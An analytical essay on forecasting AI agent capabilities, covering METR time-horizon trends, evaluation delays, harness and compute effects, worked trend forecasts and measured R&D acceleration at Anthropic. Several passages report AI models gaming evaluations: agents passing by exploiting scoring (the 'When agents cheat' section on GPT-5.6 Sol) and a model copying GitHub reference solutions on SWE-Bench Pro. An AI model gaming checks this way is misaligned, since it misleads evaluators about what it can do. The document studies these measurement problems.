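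METR's measurement gives this estimate little support. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. Two months of ordinary growth from 12 hours would give about 19 hours, which is within that interval, but 87 hours is well outside it. However, METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it tested an early version of Mythos.

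The same model name can refer to more than one version. The UK's AI Security Institute received two checkpoints, or saved states, of Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

The gap can also close quickly in a particular field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the sceptics are right, holding Mythos Preview back delayed general access to those skills by only about two weeks.

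The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its wording. Suppose someone had asked in January whether Anthropic would have a model of Fable 5's ability by 30 June. The answer would be yes if "have" meant that the model existed or had been released to the general public by then, but no if it meant that customers could use it on that day, because access did not return until 1 July.

Companies that plan to use agents need forecasts of what they will be able to buy and afford, while people who worry about accidents inside AI companies need forecasts that also cover unreleased models. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, played the main part in the July break-in. A forecast restricted to commercial products would have left that model out.

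### Measurements arrive after releases

Forecasters can't add a new model to a trend until someone has measured it. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR sets up access to the model, then chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs could finish in a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because it lacks capacity.

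The dates in METR's update log, set against the release dates, show how much longer the public can wait:

| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
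| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |

The median delay before METR publishes a figure is 36 days, while the median lead on the ECI lasts about 49 days. By the time the figure appears, the model has often lost its lead or is close to losing it. METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February, one day before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.

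METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March, before the model was announced, but did not add it to the chart until 8 May, a month after the announcement. Forecasts made from the chart in April therefore left out the strongest model METR had tested. In early September the 8 May entry was still the latest, although Anthropic and OpenAI had by then released Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

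Forecasters can remove part of this error by dating each measurement to the model's release. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecaster who treats a 36-day-old result as the state of the art on publication day starts about a fifth too low. Correct dating does not help with models that nobody has measured yet.

Forecasts also take time to collect. The leading model will often change during a survey that stays open for two months, so the first and last respondents may have different models in mind.

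### Gains after release

Even if no company released anything for six months, agents could still improve, because users can give an existing model better instructions, a better harness or more computing power for each task.

McFadyen and colleagues studied the effect of computing power at run time. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). That was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance on such benchmarks. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. Depending on the condition, it either got no feedback or was told after each answer whether it was correct.

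Larger allowances raised scores substantially on FrontierMath, on command-line work and on a broad test of expert knowledge. Two earlier cybersecurity tests showed the same pattern. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large allowances, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed allowance can therefore understate the abilities of recent models more than those of older ones, and make progress look slower than it is. Some of these gains would not carry over to ordinary work, where nobody tells an agent after each attempt whether its answer is right. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems.

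An agent's budget can also limit its score. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark on finding and handling software vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of tasks with a budget of $5 per task and 19.2% with $10. Claude Opus is expensive per token, and the cost limit cut short more than half of its runs. Lower prices alone would raise its score at a fixed budget.

Changing the harness can produce gains of a similar size. On the biology tasks in *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), without retraining any model, the average over six settings was 68.6% in a minimal harness, 78.1% after the researchers adapted the code around the model, and 81.1% when a second copy of the same model supervised the first and decided when to step in. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without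 Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar results, including a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points for Grok 4 on a coding benchmark when it ran in the harness of its developer, xAI.

METR (2026), however, found little evidence that models perform better in Claude Code or Codex than in its own general-purpose harnesses. It compared them by recalculating time horizons on many randomly resampled sets of results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code in 50.7% of the recalculations, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex in only 14.5%. METR also quadrupled the token allowance for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, to 32 million, and its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed.

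These results are compatible if the gain depends on what was limiting the model. METR's simple harness already suited its software tasks, and 8 million tokens were apparently enough. In *CyberGym-E2E* the agents were running out of money, and in *SpatialBench* the better harnesses seem to have helped mainly on tasks with many steps. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the choice of harness affected the cost of coding tasks more than the success rate for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

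Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% on a coding benchmark, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Claude range is also narrower in log-odds (0.24, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o), so the benchmark's ceiling does not explain all of the difference. However, the scores come from different sources.

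Better instructions can improve an agent's performance even when a different harness does not. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing published neuroscience data. Performance improved significantly when the researchers rewrote the prompt to address failures they had observed. Newer models also performed significantly better, but changing the harness had no significant effect on Claude Opus and made the GPT model worse. An organisation that has used the same agent for months can learn from the agent's failures in the same way, which is one reason a result from launch week may understate what the agent can do for it later.

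Some apparent gains from extra tools are false. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with open internet access copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### When frequent releases make forecasting easier

Frequent releases also help forecasters. If companies released models only once a year, each one would be a large step, and forecasters would have few data points for estimating a trend. Smaller, more frequent releases keep the best available model close to the trend and give earlier warning when the pace changes.

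METR's results for 2025 fit this view. In January 2026, METR reported that the horizons of the successive models it measured in 2025 had grown in line with the historical trend. In a post that OpenAI reviewed before publication, METR called one of these models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an incremental improvement and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend.

More data matters because single measurements are imprecise. METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings, or about a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Seven weeks of progress at that rate is less than half a doubling, so one measurement cannot show whether the pace has changed, but a series can. If the errors were independent, measuring four times as many models would halve the uncertainty about the growth rate. The actual benefit is smaller because METR does not measure every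 release and gives every model the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks can push many estimates in the same direction.

Frequent releases mostly help a trend forecast made one year ahead. When releases are seven weeks apart, the timing of the last one can change the result by a factor of at most 1.4. The horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months and sixteenfold if it doubles every three, so a better estimate of the growth rate improves the forecast more than knowing the release schedule does.

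The release schedule matters much more when forecasting whether an agent will be able to do a particular task by a particular date. Suppose a company wants an agent to prepare its annual accounts by 31 December, and the smooth curve reaches the necessary level on 10 December. The company needs a release in the remaining three weeks. If models come out every seven weeks, and the forecaster does not know when the last one appeared, the chance of a release in that window is 3/7, or 43%. With gaps of four months, it is about 17%. More frequent releases improve the company's chance of having its agent, but they make the forecast harder because 43% is close to even. The chance approaches certainty only when the gaps shrink to about three weeks.

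In practice the forecaster would not know the date of 10 December either. Two models with the same time horizon can also differ on a particular task, and the developer of the first capable model may restrict it, withdraw it or never sell it. A reliable report that a suitable model will go on sale on 15 December would help the company more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

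## How to forecast from a trend, with a worked example

A trend forecast assumes that a quantity will keep growing at its past rate. The forecaster picks a measure and a stretch of past data, fits a line, extends it to the target date and puts a range around the answer. Suppose someone had done this at the end of January 2026, just after METR published its revised time horizons, to predict the 50% horizon of the best AI model on 31 December. The arithmetic is simple, but the choices made before it can change the answer almost sixfold.

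### A measure with room left

A useful measure must still distinguish between models on the date of the forecast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stopped doing this. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two results reaches 100% about a year later, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

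Scores on newer benchmarks have approached the maximum faster. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the best score rose from 33% at its launch in August 2024 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen months later. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, the rise from under 10% to 88% described earlier took less than seven months. Someone who used that tier in December to forecast progress over the next year would have had little left to predict by June.

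Replacing a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one breaks the trend, because the scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet.

The time horizon avoids this problem, but it becomes imprecise when a model solves most of the longest tasks. The upper end of its uncertainty interval then shoots up, because there are too few failures to show where the model's limit lies, whereas a score on MMLU settles near the maximum. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

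The longest tasks in the January suite took people about 30 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Better data would be expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on such a task.

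The suite was therefore close to its limit when the year began. A careful forecaster would have specified in January which suite the forecast referred to and how to resolve it if METR could report only "at least 16 hours".

Another option is to forecast the 80% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that when Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure at 50%, its 80% horizon was still well below that limit. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. An 80% success rate is also closer to what most users need. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so a shortage of hard tasks affects the 80% figure too.

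### Choosing the data window

The data window is the period whose models are included in the fit. In January, METR published doubling times for three windows, each with a second result from its original, smaller suite. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time on the revised suite (days) | Doubling time on the original suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
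| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 195.8 (162–223) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 (107–161) | 165.3 (129–211) |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 108.9 |

A long window has more data, so one odd result affects it less. But it includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers built and trained very differently from the agents of 2026. A short window describes current methods better but uses only a few models.

Choosing between them requires a view about why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months. It considered the possibility that developers achieved this by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they probably couldn't keep doing for much more than another year. It therefore forecast that growth would most likely slow in 2026 or 2027 to a doubling every seven months. A forecaster who accepts that explanation should use the short window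 for the next few months and a slower rate after that, while one who expects AI to speed up AI research has a reason to use a faster rate instead.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the revised suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes make the trend line steeper, so part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 comes from the revision. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but it had no fixed rule for selecting tasks.

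The change barely shows in the first row of the table, partly because the two fits share their oldest data. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised suite, so it combined those models' old results with the new ones.

### Fitting and extending the line

A quantity with a constant doubling time forms a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against the date:

log₂ h = a + date / d

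Here h is the horizon, d is the doubling time in days, and a sets the height of the line. Fitting the line means choosing a and d to bring it as close as possible to the measured models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, fits separate lines for the 50% and 80% horizons, with one window starting in 2019 and another in 2023. It uses only frontier models, because with weaker ones the line would describe the average release instead of the best. Following METR's rule, it also leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This removes unreliable points, but the line then ends before the strongest models.

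Such a line describes only the measure, because capability itself has no natural unit, as Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026).

For the worked example, start from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, and METR's January estimate of its 50% horizon was 320 minutes. From then until 31 December 2026 is 402 days. With the doubling time for models since 2023, the calculation is:

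402 / 130.8 = 3.07 doublings

320 minutes × 2^3.07 = about 2,690 minutes, or 45 hours

The table repeats this for all three windows and shows the months when each line reaches 40 hours (a working week) and 167 hours (a working month).

| Window | Horizon on 31 December 2026 | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 22 hours | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 45 hours | December 2026 | September 2027 |
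| Since 2024 | 124 hours | August 2026 | February 2027 |

The highest of the three year-end forecasts is 5.6 times the lowest, although all three use the same starting model and the same published table. The dates when the lines reach a given milestone are easier to plan with. The lines reach a working week within ten months of each other, but reach a working month 17 months apart.

In April, Lee assumed that the length of tasks models can complete would double every six or seven months, and he expected models to manage week-long tasks "some time next year". If he had used only the trend since 2024, he would have expected this that summer instead of the following year.

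Changing the suite also has a large effect on the forecast. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days. Those numbers give a forecast horizon of 62 hours at the end of 2026, half the 124 hours from the revised suite.

If METR's later correction of up to 20% applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5, the three forecasts would fall to about 18, 36 and 99 hours. The real effect could be somewhat larger, because lowering the estimates for recent models also lengthens the doubling time.

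### Widening the interval

Each of these numbers needs a range to be a complete forecast. The simplest way to build the range is to express each source of error in doublings, because you can then add errors that would otherwise multiply the horizon.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations (a measure of the typical error), so the starting value has a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. The growth rate is also uncertain. A doubling time of 107 to 161 days gives between 2.5 and 3.8 doublings in 402 days, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 doublings.

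The choice of window adds the most. If the forecaster finds all three windows equally plausible, the number of doublings could be 2.0, 3.1 or 4.5. The average is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 1.0. If the three errors are independent, they combine as follows:

√(0.54² + 0.32² + 1.0²) = about 1.2 doublings

An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the median, or about 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.9. The median forecast is 320 minutes × 2^3.2, or about 50 hours, and the 80% interval runs from 17 to 144 hours.

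A forecaster who used only the window since 2023, rather than all three, would have reported 45 hours, with an interval from 26 to 78. That interval is narrower only because it treats a debatable choice of window as certain. The wider interval still involves judgement, since someone with good reason to prefer recent data should give the shortest window more weight. The wider interval also leaves out the timing of releases, which can lower the result by up to half a doubling when models come out every seven weeks.

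*The Customer Is the Builder* instead draws 10,000 random samples of the models, fits a line to each and reports the range of results from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This range shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data, but it does not cover errors in METR's tasks. The study's dates are conditional on the trend continuing.

The study also recommends fitting the line to older models only and checking how well it predicts newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised suite. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published the following month, the best model nine months later should have had a horizon of about 150 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and even the lower end of its interval, 170 minutes, was above the prediction.

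The central forecast clearly missed, partly because of its starting value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval extended up to 106 minutes, and starting from there would have given a forecast of 264 minutes, well inside the later model's interval. A forecaster who had included the uncertainty in the starting value would have been less surprised.

### Errors in the human times

So far the calculation has treated the length of each task as known. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the length estimates are too poor to support any conclusion. He mainly criticizes HCAST, which supplied the 97 tasks in the original suite that took between one minute and 30 hours. METR had an average of about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, and only the fastest person on a task could earn the bonus for speed. METR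 watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Witkin also found that models may have seen some answers in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the suite, and 11 of those had public solutions. On the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

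METR anticipated part of this criticism, arguing in its paper that even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do software tasks lasting days or weeks. The arithmetic supports this. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so a constant error of that size would delay any milestone by about 21 months at the slowest of METR's three rates and 10 months at the fastest. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has also responded to critics of the method and maintains that the central findings hold.

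Witkin answers that the errors may not be constant. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than the people METR hired, but take about the same time on the shortest ones. The long tasks would then be shorter than they appear, and horizons would be growing more slowly than measured.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. METR averages the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. The reanalysis instead allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less secure:

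- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.
- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way.

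These results support Witkin on the hours but not on the trend. He expected honest error bars on the human times to be enormous, but random errors in those times mostly cancel out over many tasks. Shared errors don't cancel, but they shift the estimates for old and new models together, so the doubling time barely changes.

METR may have given the harder tasks to its more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows, the opposite of what Witkin expects. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

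A forecaster can leave out the factor of 2.3 if METR's published figure will decide the answer, because a shared error affects the starting value and the outcome equally. The factor belongs in the interval if the question is whether agents will manage work that takes the forecaster's own staff 50 hours. Adding it as an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings widens the 80% range from 17–144 hours to about 11–220 hours.

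The effect of a small error in the doubling time grows over a year. If the middle doubling time is 10% longer or shorter, the year-end forecast changes from 45 hours to 37 or 57, respectively.

### From human time to difficulty

A trend in hours also assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line relating human time to difficulty with a flexible curve whose shape was fitted to the data, so it could be steep in some places and flat in others.

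The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so within that range a longer task is barely harder for AI than a shorter one. To check that the curve did not just fit noise, the researchers divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve's predictions beat the straight line's on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they were better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

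They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so running a model six times on one task is a poor substitute for running it on six tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially. Their method gives each model an ability score that doesn't use hours, and after rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of hours.

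This is a problem for forecasts beyond the longest tasks, because predicting 124 hours means extending both the relationship between date and ability and the one between ability and hours. There are no data to support the second above about 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could take models from 40 to 120 hours almost at once. If it is steep, horizons could stall for months while ability keeps rising. Only results on longer tasks, not a wider interval around a straight line, can show which will happen.

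How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which the time people needed to answer questions about videos poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Forecasters should check separately whether a doubling time from software applies to those kinds of work before using it.

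### When agents cheat

The scoring rules alone can change a measured time horizon more than 20-fold. METR published 50% horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. These values differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting the scoring. METR got the lowest value by counting those attempts as failures and the highest by counting them as successes.

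A forecast of useful work should count cheating as failure, since the customer gets nothing useful. This gives the lowest value, which may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is the hardest choice to justify for such a forecast, although it does match what the automatic scorer recorded.

The three values also show that one measurement does little to settle which window to use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 227 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and the three lines in the worked example predict horizons of 12, 18 and 32 hours for that date. If cheating counts as failure, the model's horizon was slightly below the slowest line's prediction. With either of the other values, it was more than twice the fastest line's prediction. A forecast that doesn't specify how to count cheating could therefore be judged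 too high or too low from the same runs.

### Forecasting in two steps

A forecaster can also predict agent performance from a broader measure of ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's general capability from its release date, then used that prediction to estimate its score as an agent. This helps because general capability has been measured for many models over a long period, whereas a new agent benchmark may have results for only a few.

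*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted in February 2025 that, by the beginning of 2026, agents with a simple harness and little preparation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model when the year began. Anthropic reported a score of 81% for it, and it scored about 74% in a minimal harness. The forecast was therefore six points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple ones. The gap between simple and elaborate harnesses was about seven points instead of the predicted 33, which fits the other evidence that stronger models depend less on the harness.

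The same approach works for time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This is almost exactly the doubling time METR found for the 50% horizon since 2023. The agreement gives some support for using the middle window, though many of the same models contribute to both results.

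The forecast starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours in April 2026. By 31 December the ECI trend rises 10.3 points, or 2.1 doublings, which gives an 80% horizon of about 17 hours. The result is sensitive to the rule of thumb for how many points a doubling takes. Four points would give 24 hours, and six would give 13.

A two-step forecast can estimate a new model's horizon from its ECI score before METR has measured it. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used this method with Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But errors from both steps add up, and the second step, converting the score to a horizon, can fail if developers improve agents in ways that general benchmarks don't capture.

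### METR's update of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. Its longer tasks made it possible again to measure some further improvement.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

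This allows a check on the January forecast before the year is over. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 283 days after Claude Opus 4.5. The three windows predict the following horizons for that date:

| Window | Predicted horizon on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 49 hours |

If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the fastest trend line gave the closest forecast, which was somewhat too high. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in 283 days implies a doubling time of 97 days. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected for 2026 or 2027 had not clearly begun by September.

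This check is rough because METR measured the two models on different suites, and the January revision showed that changing the tasks alone can raise a model's horizon by 55%. "About a working week" is also a rounded figure. But the slowest line would be right only if the new suite had inflated GPT-6 Astra's horizon almost threefold, which is more than any change METR reported in January.

A forecaster can now replace the starting point with the new data. A time horizon of 40 hours on 3 September, doubling every 3.6 months, reaches about 85 hours by 31 December. This is higher than the 50-hour median from the January data but well inside the interval of 17 to 144 hours. It is higher mostly because the new forecast gives no weight to the slow growth before 2023.

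The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks whose answers a program can check. The models did much worse when METR tested them on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. METR also had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's account of a report by MIT Technology Review.

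Training methods probably explain this. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can immediately check an answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often warned against reading too much into benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

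Nobody can yet fit a trend to the judgement tasks. A growth rate requires at least two measurements, and when none of a model's designs is useful, the result does not show how close the model came. Until METR repeats these tests on later models, forecasters have to estimate separately, and with a much wider interval, when agents will plan research as well as carry it out.

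## How to judge whether progress is speeding up

The forecasts from METR's data assumed that the doubling time would stay the same. If it changes, the errors in the forecasts grow quickly. Suppose a forecaster expects the time horizon to double three times in a year and so grow to eight times its length. If progress is twice as fast, the horizon doubles six times and grows to 64 times its length.

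Progress is speeding up when the time horizon's doubling time gets shorter, or when models gain more index points per year than before. Exponential growth alone is not enough. A horizon that doubles every four months gains more hours with each doubling, but a trend forecast already includes those gains. A capability jump is not enough either, because it can raise the trend line once without changing its slope.

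It takes months of data to distinguish faster progress from chance. For 17 November 2026, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for a record-setting model was about six points above its trend line, which rises by 14 points a year. If the best models sped up to 1.3 times that rate, they would take about 17 months to get six points above the old line, compared with about six months at 1.9 times the rate and 11 weeks at three times. The waits would actually be somewhat longer because the interval widens with time.

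### How AI could change its own rate of progress

AI developers use agents to write code and run experiments. Better agents can speed up this research, which produces the next agents sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 9/16 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast.

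Research also tends to get harder as developers use up the easier ideas. Suppose a gain of 15 index points makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next 15 points take twice as much research. The next gain then takes a third longer, unless the developer adds people or computing power. Runaway progress requires each gain to speed up research by more than the work increases, so AI can help researchers a great deal without causing it.

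That help is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), the first author of the original time-horizon study, argues that the figure still implies a large effect. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, which may not be true of code that agents write. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

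A claim that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive met more resistance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. The author considers that very unlikely.

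Employees' estimates are higher still. In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that it had struggled to get calibrated answers to such questions in its own past research.

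### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, including those the public cannot see. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and spending on agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

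The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method of analysis, so a figure below 1.5 is still defensible.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's summary, adds that most of the staff who worked on the project hold this view, and that they still disagree among themselves.

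METR is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, so computing power cannot explain the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Human researchers still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI mainly assists them. There are signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon.

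The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore be making its research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). This calculation assumes that the causes add up separately, although in practice they probably reinforce each other.

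According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A company's models can improve at twice their old pace even if AI has not doubled the speed of its research.

The private version of Anthropic's Risk Report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a central estimate of the acceleration just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, although it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section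 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

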